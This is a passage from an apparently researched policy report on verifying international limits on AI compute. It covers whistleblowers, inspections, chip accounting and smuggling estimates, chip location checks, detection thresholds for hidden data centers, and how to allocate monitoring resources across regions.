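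Their whistleblower programme tries to use such partial knowledge. Relevant employees would regularly visit an office secured by the monitoring body, where they would privately check the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work and report anything that didn't match. A cooling engineer might notice that a building he had worked in was missing from the list of sites. Because all of them would go and stay for the same length of time, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Workers could be offered asylum and money, with rewards paid only after the allegation had been independently confirmed.

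The method would be expensive to apply everywhere. Baker and colleagues point out that the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have about 100,000 employees, so only the most relevant employees could attend. The host might also send the wrong people. The monitoring body could check names against publications and social media, and test whether attendees knew what their supposed jobs required.

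Financial rewards for whistleblowers have a good record in domestic cases. Wasil and colleagues describe one in which three whistleblowers reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle the case in 2016, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. American law protected them, but a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government data center could face prosecution for espionage, and so could an American who revealed a secret US one. Baker and colleagues say it's unclear whether any incentives would overcome a major effort to keep staff loyal and limit what each team knows.

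Interviews don't require anyone to come forward. Inspectors can ask several people the same narrow questions separately and compare the answers, since a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that better lie detection would make such interviews more credible. Baker and colleagues agree it could help, but they don't recommend developing it because governments could easily abuse it.

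National intelligence agencies don't need the host country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than discovering them itself. A government with a spy inside a foreign programme usually can't publish the evidence without endangering the source. But it can use that intelligence to choose the site for a challenge inspection, and the inspectors' findings can be made public.

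The agencies that supply tips may have reasons to mislead. An inspectorate that acts on their tips risks becoming a tool of one side, so it would need to check each tip against satellite or power data where possible.

### What inspections give away

A state may refuse an inspection because it is cheating, or because it has legitimate secrets in the same building. According to Daley (2026) in War on the Rocks, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. States need enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but access can reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if the host can safely give enough access to satisfy the inspecting side.

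The gap is harder to close when forbidden and permitted activities share the same facilities. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are easy to recognise and have no civilian use, and biotechnology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large AI cluster falls in between, because it is conspicuous but the same chips may serve commercial customers one day and an intelligence agency the next.

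Iran's experience will make some governments more cautious about accepting inspectors. After US and Israeli attacks in June 2025, the IAEA lost access to the country's safeguarded facilities. The agency maintained that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances (IAEA, 2025). According to Tabnak's *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران*, Iran replied that the agreement has no provisions for wartime, and by September 2026 it regarded a later inspection arrangement, made in Cairo, as over. The attacks show that accepting inspectors doesn't protect a site from attack, though they don't prove that inspections exposed the main sites, which were already public knowledge.

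Daley proposes to address the trade-off with a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the data needed to check compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore unrelated secrets. The host should also be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it an open question whether anyone can do this for AI compute against a hostile state. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with power data and hiring records. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

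Experience elsewhere is a reason to be less pessimistic. Managed access and narrow reporting have let hosts answer a narrow question without giving away a design. New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while the host kept the warheads covered. Since the 1980s, IAEA inspectors have checked uranium enrichment plants whose centrifuge designs are secret. They enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year, at about two hours' notice, and follow agreed routes.

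Inspectors looking for undeclared data centers similarly need to know only whether a building contains a large number of AI chips, and they can find out with every screen switched off. The host could cover customers' names and lock away storage drives. If the building turned out to be a warehouse or a bitcoin mine, the inspectors could leave without learning much else.

The precedents help less with checking what a cluster computes. The host of a challenge inspection at a chemical plant may log off its computers to protect unrelated data, but an inspector at an AI data center would need to examine the records on the computers. Baker and colleagues propose using special equipment to analyse such data confidentially, but much of that technology isn't ready.

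Military and intelligence data centers are difficult to inspect even if inspectors only want to count the chips, because the number may be secret and any filter that reported it would reveal it. The United States and Russia disclosed how many long-range missiles they had, but by then both had accepted rough parity, and neither expected a small lead to be decisive. A government that thought a lead in AI might be decisive would have much more reason to keep inspectors out. Some of the roughly 100 false alarms in the screening example could easily be military or intelligence data centers.

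## How much compute could remain hidden?

Public data can't rule out a hidden stock of around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the world's AI compute in March 2026. Nobody has shown that such a stock exists, and the figure involves a lot of guesswork. It comes from counting chips, which puts an upper limit on the hidden total. Searching for buildings puts an upper limit on the size of any single site that a monitor could overlook, currently around 10 MW, though a state that tried hard to conceal a site might be able to hide a larger one.

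### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chip accounting works like a stocktake in a shop:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips scrapped or not yet sold

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to make a rough estimate of how many AI chips could remain unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They don't say which chips they expect to trace, so this final figure is a judgement.

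Epoch's total of 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. The number of physical chips is smaller, because a newer chip such as Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. This hardly changes the percentages, but an inspector checking serial numbers would need to know whether the total was in physical chips or H100-equivalents.

Finding out who owns a chip is much easier than finding out where it is. Epoch AI doesn't try to establish which country the chips in its ownership data are in. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips at located sites in November 2025 at 15%, or about 3 million, which would leave at least 12.7 million with a known owner but no known location. With Epoch's later figure of 5.2 million located by the end of March, that number is still at least 10.5 million.

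For American companies, this gap exists mostly because outsiders lack information. Google and Microsoft know where their chips are and could declare them. The Chinese figure is less informative, because Epoch groups together all the chips it infers were sold to companies based in China. A US monitor would care most about those 1.12 million chips, but Epoch gives only their owners' nationality.

The amount of hidden compute could also exceed the million, because that figure excludes every chip with a known owner. If a government ran a secret project through a well-known company, the project's chips would be among the 15.7 million with known owners.

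Koopmanschap and Barten use one million H100s as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That is far too high for a single site. A million H100s would draw about 1,300 MW, more than the largest data center on Epoch AI's list, a 1,037 MW Amazon site in Indiana. Satellites would be very unlikely to miss a site that large. The figure makes more sense as a rough limit on all hidden sites combined.

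Some chips will look missing even if nobody is hiding them, because they may not start running in a data center until weeks or months after the vendor records the sale. The world's stock was growing by about a million H100-equivalents a month in early 2026, so a one-month delay would leave about a million unlocated. If growth continued at that pace, the total reached about 28 million by early December, and 5% of that would be 1.4 million.

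### Smuggled chips

Some chips are not in the country listed in their sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. That was about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch made two estimates and combined them. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In simplified form, the calculation is:

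smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the 300,000 reached China and the cases represent 25% of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. At a detection rate of 10%, the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80%, about 190,000. Epoch based its central value of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

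The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each one sells. It gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, as the two methods use largely different evidence. The analyst Aqib Zakaria's earlier estimate for ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents, is a less useful comparison because both it and Epoch's grey-market model draw on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

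Epoch's ownership data leave smuggled chips out of the Chinese total. Since vendors sold these chips to someone, most are probably counted in the world total under another owner. A monitor that relied on the 1.12 million figure could miss more than a third of China's compute.

Smuggled chips wouldn't necessarily stay hidden under a future treaty, though. Selling them is legal inside China, and many buyers probably wanted them for ordinary business. China might declare these chips if the treaty protected their owners from American penalties.

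Megaspeed is an example of chip accounting applied to a single company. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch quotes, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia AI chips since 2023, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of only about 86,000. Comparing the two figures revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips without a search for suspicious buildings, but it didn't show where the chips had gone. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

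### Why 98.5% can leave a large remainder

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centers that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports the team's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide easily, and the governments would trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

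The 98.5% is a tentative forecast of what a cooperative search could achieve. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that its modelling remains substantially uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give a figure of about 99%, but this is the share of AI compute in data centers large enough to declare. Owners may choose not to declare them.

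Even if the forecast is right, 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is a lot of hardware:

| Chips that might be missing | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | IT power at 1.3 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular company known as owner | 4.5 million | 22% | about 5,900 MW |
| Still unaccounted for after further tracing | about 1 million | 5% | about 1,300 MW |
| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025 (median) | 660,000 | about 3% | about 860 MW |
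| Untracked under Plan A | 300,000 | 1.5% | about 390 MW |

The categories overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total. The power would also be lower if many of the chips were newer than the H100. If the 300,000 in the last row all worked on one training run at 40% utilisation, they would complete 10^26 operations in about ten days. (The Plan A team nevertheless thinks a covert project on that scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.)

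The amount of hidden compute also depends on whether the 1.5% is a share of the world's chips or of China's. Astral Codex Ten first gives 98.5% for existing chips in general, then concludes that the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of China's. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Missing 1.5% of those would leave about 28,000 hidden. If the missing 1.5% of the world's chips were all in China, 300,000 would be hidden, or about 16% of China's compute.

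A monitor would need a very accurate estimate of the world's total to confirm that it had found 98.5% of the chips. Suppose it has located 19.9 million H100-equivalents and estimates that the world has 20.2 million, give or take 5%. The number missing could then be anything from zero to 1.3 million. Finding more chips would help, and so would a better estimate of how many exist.

### What would tighten the count

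Production records would probably improve the total most, because they would replace estimates based on revenue with counts. Few companies would have to provide them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for AI chips and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory those chips use. An auditor could compare the memory delivered with the number of finished chips a company reported, and ask what had happened to any large surplus of memory.

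The same audit would have to cover Chinese factories such as those of SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, and would need China's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory isn't an immediate concern, because making frontier AI chips takes a plant too large and complex to build in secret.

Under Plan A, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a registry would track each chip from the factory to a data center. Chip factories, their customers and the data centers that house the chips would all have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. The resale rule is important because every diversion case known to Epoch went through a middleman.

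According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration adopted rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to check who their customers are and how well the chips are protected against theft. The rules were part of a policy of allowing sales of certain chips to China.

Customs records can show when a company imports more hardware than its sites seem to hold, as with Megaspeed. But when a record gives only the hardware's monetary value, it is hard to work out the number of chips. Epoch had to estimate the mix of models in the $2.5 billion of hardware in the Supermicro case, and arrived at about 80,000 chips, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s.

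Records become out of date if somebody moves the chips after delivery. Nvidia already inspects some large installations. A broker described a $120 million order that was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff. Epoch still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted, so one visit at installation may not be enough to confirm that chips stay where they were installed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could begin this immediately, but inspectors would need physical access to the sites.

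### Chips that confirm their own location

The United Nations brief divides the ways of verifying compute into controlling where hardware goes and changing how it is designed. The main design change for locating chips is a check based on signal delay. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

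maximum distance = response time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the message travelling both ways. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km and could be in a data center in Malaysia. It couldn't be in southern China, about 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply proves little without repeated measurements.

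The check places a chip within an area hundreds of kilometres wide, so it would not identify a building. That makes it less intrusive, and it is still precise enough to show that a chip registered in Malaysia hasn't moved to China. Its main weakness is that someone could extract the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who did so could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and they think current chips probably need better protection against tampering. The check also covers only chips equipped for it. If one of those stops replying, the monitor at least knows which owner to ask.

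The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips exported from the United States. The US House Select Committee on competition with China has urged Congress to pass it. The bill is meant to enforce export controls, so it would be less useful for verifying a treaty. It would not cover Huawei's chips, which may make up a growing share of the chips a US monitor needs to find.

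China has already objected to the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". China has reason for concern, since a foreign company could use the same access to do more than measure a delay.

A mutual agreement might ease distrust of location checks if both countries could examine the design and the same check applied to American chips. But Plan A would eventually also equip chips with software that lets either government halt their work, and a government that distrusts a location check will presumably distrust that software even more.

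### The smallest site a monitor can find

Even a very good count doesn't show where the missing chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. (They allow 1 kW for each. At 1.3 kW, 10 MW would supply about 7,700 H100s.)

The detection limit comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier for satellite images, which missed only four data centers, drawing 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results fit any limit between those two sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort or an intelligence agency's equipment might find smaller sites.

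Detection probably also gets harder around this size because of how data centers are cooled. Large cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller cooling equipment is common on other buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units of a kind that could cool 100 H100-equivalents.

| Site size in H100-equivalents | Power at 1 kW each | If nobody tries to hide it | Data centers worldwide above that power |
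|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | Fewer than 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive outside | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The assessments in the third column are Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements. No one has published a field test in which monitors searched for hidden sites of known sizes. The counts are from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who warned that they had probably missed many data centers in China and many that companies run for themselves.

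As sites get smaller, power records become less useful at about the same rate. A 0.1 MW site would be one of millions of customers with similar demand. Small sites also employ fewer people, so there are fewer potential informants and fewer documents.

Other sensors are little help in finding the data centers that remain hidden. Seismic instruments can detect vibrations from compressors and fans, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion. Internet traffic is a weak clue because the heavy communication between chips stays inside the data center.

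Data centers are harder to find if a state is actively hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that hidden sites of that size can't be ruled out with full confidence. The 10 MW limit therefore describes what a monitor could overlook by accident, and a determined state may be able to hide a larger site.

### How much compute fits in 10 MW

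As chips improve, more compute can stay hidden under a fixed limit of 10 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that AI supercomputers' performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. At that rate, the compute that fits in 10 MW doubles about every 2.4 years.

Epoch's data show how much this already varies between sites. The table applies each site's ratio of compute to IT power to a 10 MW data center, then calculates how long a run of 10^26 operations would take at 40% utilisation:

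| Chips like those at | H100-equivalents in 10 MW | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site | about 4,800 | about 610 days |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site | about 7,900 | about 370 days |
| Google's Omaha site today | about 8,400 | about 340 days |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | about 11,800 | about 250 days |
| Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene | about 12,400 | about 230 days |
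| Google's Omaha site, projected for 2028 | about 22,900 | about 130 days |

The times assume that each chip's 16-bit speed is proportional to the 8-bit speed Epoch uses for its conversions. They also depend on Epoch's estimates of which chips each site contains, so the differences between neighbouring rows may not be real. The difference between Horinger and Abilene is too large for errors in those estimates to explain.

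A monitor watching China has a temporary advantage. As long as Chinese data centers depend on less efficient Huawei chips, an overlooked 10 MW site there would hold less compute than one full of the latest American chips. Smuggling reduces that advantage, since Epoch estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s.

To keep finding sites with the same computing capacity, a monitor would have to detect sites that draw less power each year. At the historical rate of improvement in energy efficiency, the compute that needs 10 MW today would need about 3.1 MW in four years, which is roughly the size of the largest data center that Clymer's classifier missed.

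Spreading training over many small sites would make site detection even less effective. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of buildings and relying more on informants.

Chip tracking would also limit how much compute a hidden site could gain from better chips. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, the owner of a hidden site could not replace old chips with more efficient ones, so a 10 MW site would hold no more compute than when tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that as the relevant amount of compute gets smaller, site searches will fail well before chip tracking does. Searches would still be needed to find chips that were already unaccounted for when tracking began.

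## How should monitoring be divided among regions?

A monitor looking for unaccounted-for chips will always have more places to search than satellites, analysts and inspectors to search them. There appears to be no published study of how best to divide these resources among regions for AI compute. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, compare verification methods rather than ways to split a fixed budget between countries. But researchers who site fire stations and place sensors in water pipes have worked on the same mathematical problem for decades, and much of what they learned applies here.

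The problem is simplest when hidden sites don't react to the monitoring, for instance because a state built them before the agreement and can't easily move them. (A state that can watch the monitor and pick another region is a harder opponent.)

### Four surveys, three regions

Suppose there is one undeclared data center, and the monitor thinks it is in region A with probability 0.5, in B with probability 0.3 and in C with probability 0.2. The monitor can afford four surveys. Each covers one region and has a 50% chance of finding the site if it is there. With a, b and c surveys in the three regions, the chance of success is:

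0.5 × (1 − 0.5^a) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^b) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^c)

Putting all four surveys in A, the most likely region, gives a detection probability of 0.469. No number of surveys there could raise this above 0.5. Two surveys in A and one each in B and C give 0.625, the highest possible with four surveys.

The monitor can find this split by placing one survey at a time wherever it adds the most:

| Survey | Gain in A | Gain in B | Gain in C | Best choice | Running total |
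|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.100 | A | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.100 | B | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.100 | A | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.100 | C | 0.625 |

B comes second because an unsuccessful survey of A makes it more likely that the site is elsewhere. The probability that the site is in A falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the probability that it is in B rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

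The probabilities would be guesses in practice, so it's worth checking how much a bad guess costs:

| Surveys in A, B and C | Guesses correct | All regions equally likely | A and C the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.550 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.469 | 0.313 | 0.188 |

Spreading the surveys costs little if the monitor is right and helps a great deal if it is wrong.

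The example assumes that a second survey of A has an independent 50% chance of finding the site. If the analysts would repeat their first mistake, the second survey adds nothing and the 2-1-1 split finds the site only half the time. A monitor that returns to a region should therefore use a different sensor or team where it can.

### The covering problem

Church and ReVelle's *The Maximal Covering Location Problem* (1974) gives the general form. The task is to place a fixed number of facilities, such as ambulance stations, so that as many people as possible live within a set distance of one:

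maximise Σ aᵢyᵢ

subject to yᵢ ≤ Σ xⱼ (adding up the locations j within reach of place i), and Σ xⱼ = p (adding up all locations)

Here aᵢ is the population of place i, and p is the number of facilities. xⱼ is 1 if location j has a facility and 0 if not, and yᵢ is 1 if place i is covered and 0 if not. The first condition means a place counts as covered only if at least one facility is within reach. A place within reach of three facilities still counts once.

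A monitor could set aᵢ to the hidden compute it expects in district i and treat inspection offices or daily satellite orders as the facilities. Murray (2016) notes in *Maximal Coverage Location Problem* that commercial mapping packages such as ArcGIS include the method.

The greedy algorithm places one asset at a time wherever it adds the most. It found the best split in the survey example, but it can miss the best split when assets overlap. For example, a monitor might have six districts in a row, with equal expected compute in each, and enough money for two inspection offices. A western office would reach districts 1 to 3, an eastern office 4 to 6, and a central office 2 to 5. The greedy algorithm opens the central office first because it covers the most districts. Either of the other offices then adds only one more district, for a total of five, while the western and eastern offices together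 would have covered all six.

Church and ReVelle tested the greedy algorithm on 27 problems using a network of 55 places. It missed the best answer in more than 60% of them but always achieved at least 90% of the best coverage. They attribute the high coverage partly to a dense area that one facility could mostly cover, so the algorithm may do worse on a map where hidden compute is more evenly spread.

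There is also a guarantee for any map. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*, proved that the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. As *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) explains, with k assets to place, each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best plan. After k steps, the gap is at most:

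(1 − 1/k)^k of the best value

With two assets, the greedy plan achieves at least 75% of the best plan's value. In the example with six districts, it achieved 83%. The guarantee is 68% for four assets and approaches 63% as the number of assets grows. These percentages are relative to the best plan and are not the chance of finding a site. With a 63% guarantee, if the best plan would find a site 40% of the time, the greedy plan would find it at least 25% of the time.

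The monitor can improve the guarantee by doing more calculation. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) analyses a version that tries every possible first placement and chooses the rest greedily. For four assets, this raises the guarantee from 68% to 78%. The paper also proves that no algorithm limited to a similar number of calculations can guarantee more.

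For a few dozen regions, a monitor can usually compute the exact answer instead of approximating it, as Church and ReVelle did for their 55 places. The greedy algorithm is still useful because it produces a ranked list, so the monitor knows what to add next if the budget grows and what to cut if it shrinks.

### When an extra sensor is worth more than the last

The guarantee holds only if adding an asset never reduces the total and there are diminishing returns, meaning that an asset adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger collection that includes the small one. Mathematicians call this second condition submodularity. In *Sensor placement for fault location identification in water networks* (2015), for example, the more pipe failures the existing sensors can detect, the fewer new ones another sensor is likely to add.

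Some of a monitor's assets are more useful together than separately. To calculate a district's unexplained power load, the monitor needs a meter on every line into the district. If there are ten lines, the first nine meters may be nearly useless until the tenth is installed. A monitor that always buys the asset with the largest immediate benefit would never buy the first meter. Inspectors also depend on wide-area searches, because without a short list of sites they mostly visit buildings that contain no undeclared data center. The monitor can often solve this problem by treating a bundle, such as all ten meters, as a single asset.

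The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee applies only when every asset uses the same share of the budget, but bundles differ in price. The guarantee also drops to half the best value if each country limits the number of inspections it accepts.

Governments may also insist on a minimum level of monitoring in every country. Church and ReVelle show that this kind of requirement can greatly reduce coverage elsewhere. With five facilities, they could place 609 of 640 people within 10 units of distance, but 12 were more than 15 units away. When they required everyone to be within 15 units, at most 354 people could be within 10, which is 255 fewer. The loss would be different on another map, so a monitor should calculate it before negotiators promise equal treatment.

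### Combining layers

A region may have several kinds of monitoring at once. If satellites would find a given site with probability 0.5, grid records with probability 0.4 and informants with probability 0.3, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79

Wasil and colleagues compare combining monitoring methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Combining methods improves coverage only if they miss different data centers.

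Detection layers are often not independent. A data center with its own power station may be missing from billing records, substation readings and connection requests alike, and a closed country can both withhold its grid records and frighten off informants. Suppose half of all hidden sites are in a closed region where only satellites work, and satellites find 50% of sites in every region. If grid records and informants find 80% and 60% of sites in the open region, their average success rates across both regions are 40% and 30%. The combined chance of finding a site is then 0.96 in the open region and 0.5 in the closed one, an average of 0.73. This is only a little below the 0.79 that independent layers with the same average rates would give, but the monitor is about as likely to miss a site in the closed region as to find it.

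The same feature of a site can also weaken one layer of monitoring and strengthen another. On-site turbines keep a site's power use out of grid records but may make the site easier for satellites to find. The monitor should therefore estimate the combined chance of detection for each type of site before averaging across types.

Baker and colleagues describe their six main layers as "largely independent" and think each could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. That is a reasonable design goal, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, which are closest to being ready, would both be less effective if a state chose its most loyal staff for the work.

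Adding layers also adds false alarms. If each of the three layers wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 ordinary buildings, about 300 buildings will have at least one flag, but only about three will have two or more. Waiting for a second flag, however, lowers the chance of finding the real site from 0.79 to 0.35. It makes sense to follow up single flags where inspections are plentiful and to wait for a second flag where each visit is diplomatically sensitive.

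### What should set the weights

The value of searching a region depends on three things:

value of a search = chance of a hidden site × its likely compute × chance that the search finds it

Spare power, access to chips, construction capacity and fibre affect the first two. The quality of records and the host's willingness to admit inspectors mostly affect the third. No published study seems to have estimated these weights for real countries, so a monitor would have to start from judgement and revise it as searches succeed or fail.

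It would be a mistake to give each factor a score and add them up, because a data center needs both power and chips, and plenty of one can't replace the other. Compare two invented regions, at 1.3 kW of IT power per H100:

| | Region D | Region E |
|---|---|---|
| Spare power | 500 MW | 100 MW |
| H100s that this power could run | about 385,000 | about 77,000 |
| H100-equivalents that could be missing there | 20,000 | 300,000 |
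| Largest possible hidden stock | 20,000 | about 77,000 |

Region D has five times as much spare power as region E, but region E could hide nearly four times as much compute. A state can raise the limits by building generators or smuggling in more chips, which is one reason to recalculate the weights regularly.

Construction capacity mainly determines how soon a site could open, and therefore how often the monitor needs to check a region. A region with idle factories and large existing power connections deserves extra weight because converting a building would be faster than putting up a new one. Fibre matters mainly where several smaller sites could operate together, so a new high-capacity link between two unremarkable industrial estates would be a reason to look at both.

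A region that publishes little deserves some extra suspicion because it is harder to rule out, but it is also harder to search. In the three-region example, suppose surveys of A succeed only 10% of the time. The first survey there adds 0.05, compared with 0.15 in B, so the greedy monitor would send two surveys to B and one to C before considering A. The calculation is correct, but following it would leave the most likely region nearly unwatched. The monitor should take this as a sign that A needs a different kind of asset.

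### Matching assets to hosts

Satellites work with or without a region's permission, while grid records are useful only where someone will share them. It can therefore be better to use satellites in closed regions, even if they are the weaker tool. Suppose a hidden site is equally likely to be in a cooperative region or a closed one. Satellites would reveal it 50% of the time in either region, and grid records would reveal it 60% of the time in the cooperative region and never in the closed one. Using both methods in the cooperative region would find the site 40% of the time overall, while moving the satellites to the closed region would raise that to 55%. Moving them is better unless the probability that the site is in the cooperative region exceeds about 71%.

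In a cooperative country, the monitor could begin with electricity totals for each district and ask utilities to explain any large amount unaccounted for. It would order close-up images only for the few buildings still unexplained, and send inspectors to those that looked suspicious. The host country could reduce the work further with two rules that Scher and Thiergart consider highly feasible within one or two years. The first would keep AI chips out of buildings with other power-hungry computing, so that a site's total power reading would indicate how much power its AI computing used. The second would keep AI data centers off sensitive military sites, where inspections could leak secrets.

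A closed country would get most of the satellite time, particularly for new construction and old factories with large power supplies. Outside the country, the monitor could examine chip sales and customs data, and intelligence agencies could look for informants. The two sides might still agree to something modest, such as a commitment not to interfere with each other's satellites, which Wasil and colleagues suggest modeling on the START nuclear treaties. Inspectors can do little until the host lets them in, so money set aside for them there would be better spent on analysts.

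The third kind of host is a country where foreign companies own or rent most of the hardware. Malaysia, with its very large new data centers in Johor, is the obvious candidate. The best evidence may be in company and customs records, as with Megaspeed. Wasil and colleagues also suggest having banks flag unusually large hardware purchases. The host government may have few secrets in these buildings, so it could be fairly relaxed about inspectors, but the operator and its customers may object. A monitor would therefore want the right to visit written into the operator's licence before the chips arrive.

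A host country can also change category. In November 2025 the head of the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the facilities unaffected by the June attacks, but that restoring full inspections would take more engagement. A monitor that relied entirely on inspectors in a friendly country would have no other source of information if that country later restricted access. Occasional satellite images of cooperative countries are a cheap precaution because they give analysts a baseline for later images.

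### The nuclear-test-ban network

The closest working example of monitoring planned by region is the International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs to detect nuclear explosions. According to CTBTO (2025), 301 of the 321 planned stations had been installed by June 2025, and another 16 laboratories analyse radioactive samples. The plan is for 170 stations to detect vibrations in the ground, 80 to detect radioactive particles and gases, 60 to detect low-frequency sound in the air, and 11 to detect sound in the oceans.

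National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that the planners chose locations to maximise global coverage without focusing on particular countries. The report gives the network's performance as the smallest event that at least three stations would detect with 90% probability, which is enough to estimate a location. In 2007, with 38 of the 50 primary seismic stations sending data, the thresholds were:

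| Area | Magnitude | Explosive yield where rock carries waves well | Yield where it carries them poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons |

The coverage was deliberately global but not equal across regions. Seismic detection was weakest in the southern oceans, where a second layer of sensors, underwater microphones, filled much of the gap.

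States then add their own sensors where they are most worried. The National Research Council estimates that seismic arrays in Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen can detect explosions of 5 to 15 tons at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. An AI agreement could divide monitoring in the same way, with a shared system providing minimum coverage everywhere and states aiming their own satellites mainly at rivals. The shared system would also produce evidence that governments could discuss openly, which they often can't do with their own intelligence.

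An organization that monitors data centers could publish the same kind of map, showing the smallest site it would have a 90% chance of finding in each region within, say, a year. This threshold might be 10 MW in a country with open records and 100 MW in a closed one. Governments could then see where another satellite or a better data-sharing agreement would lower the threshold most.

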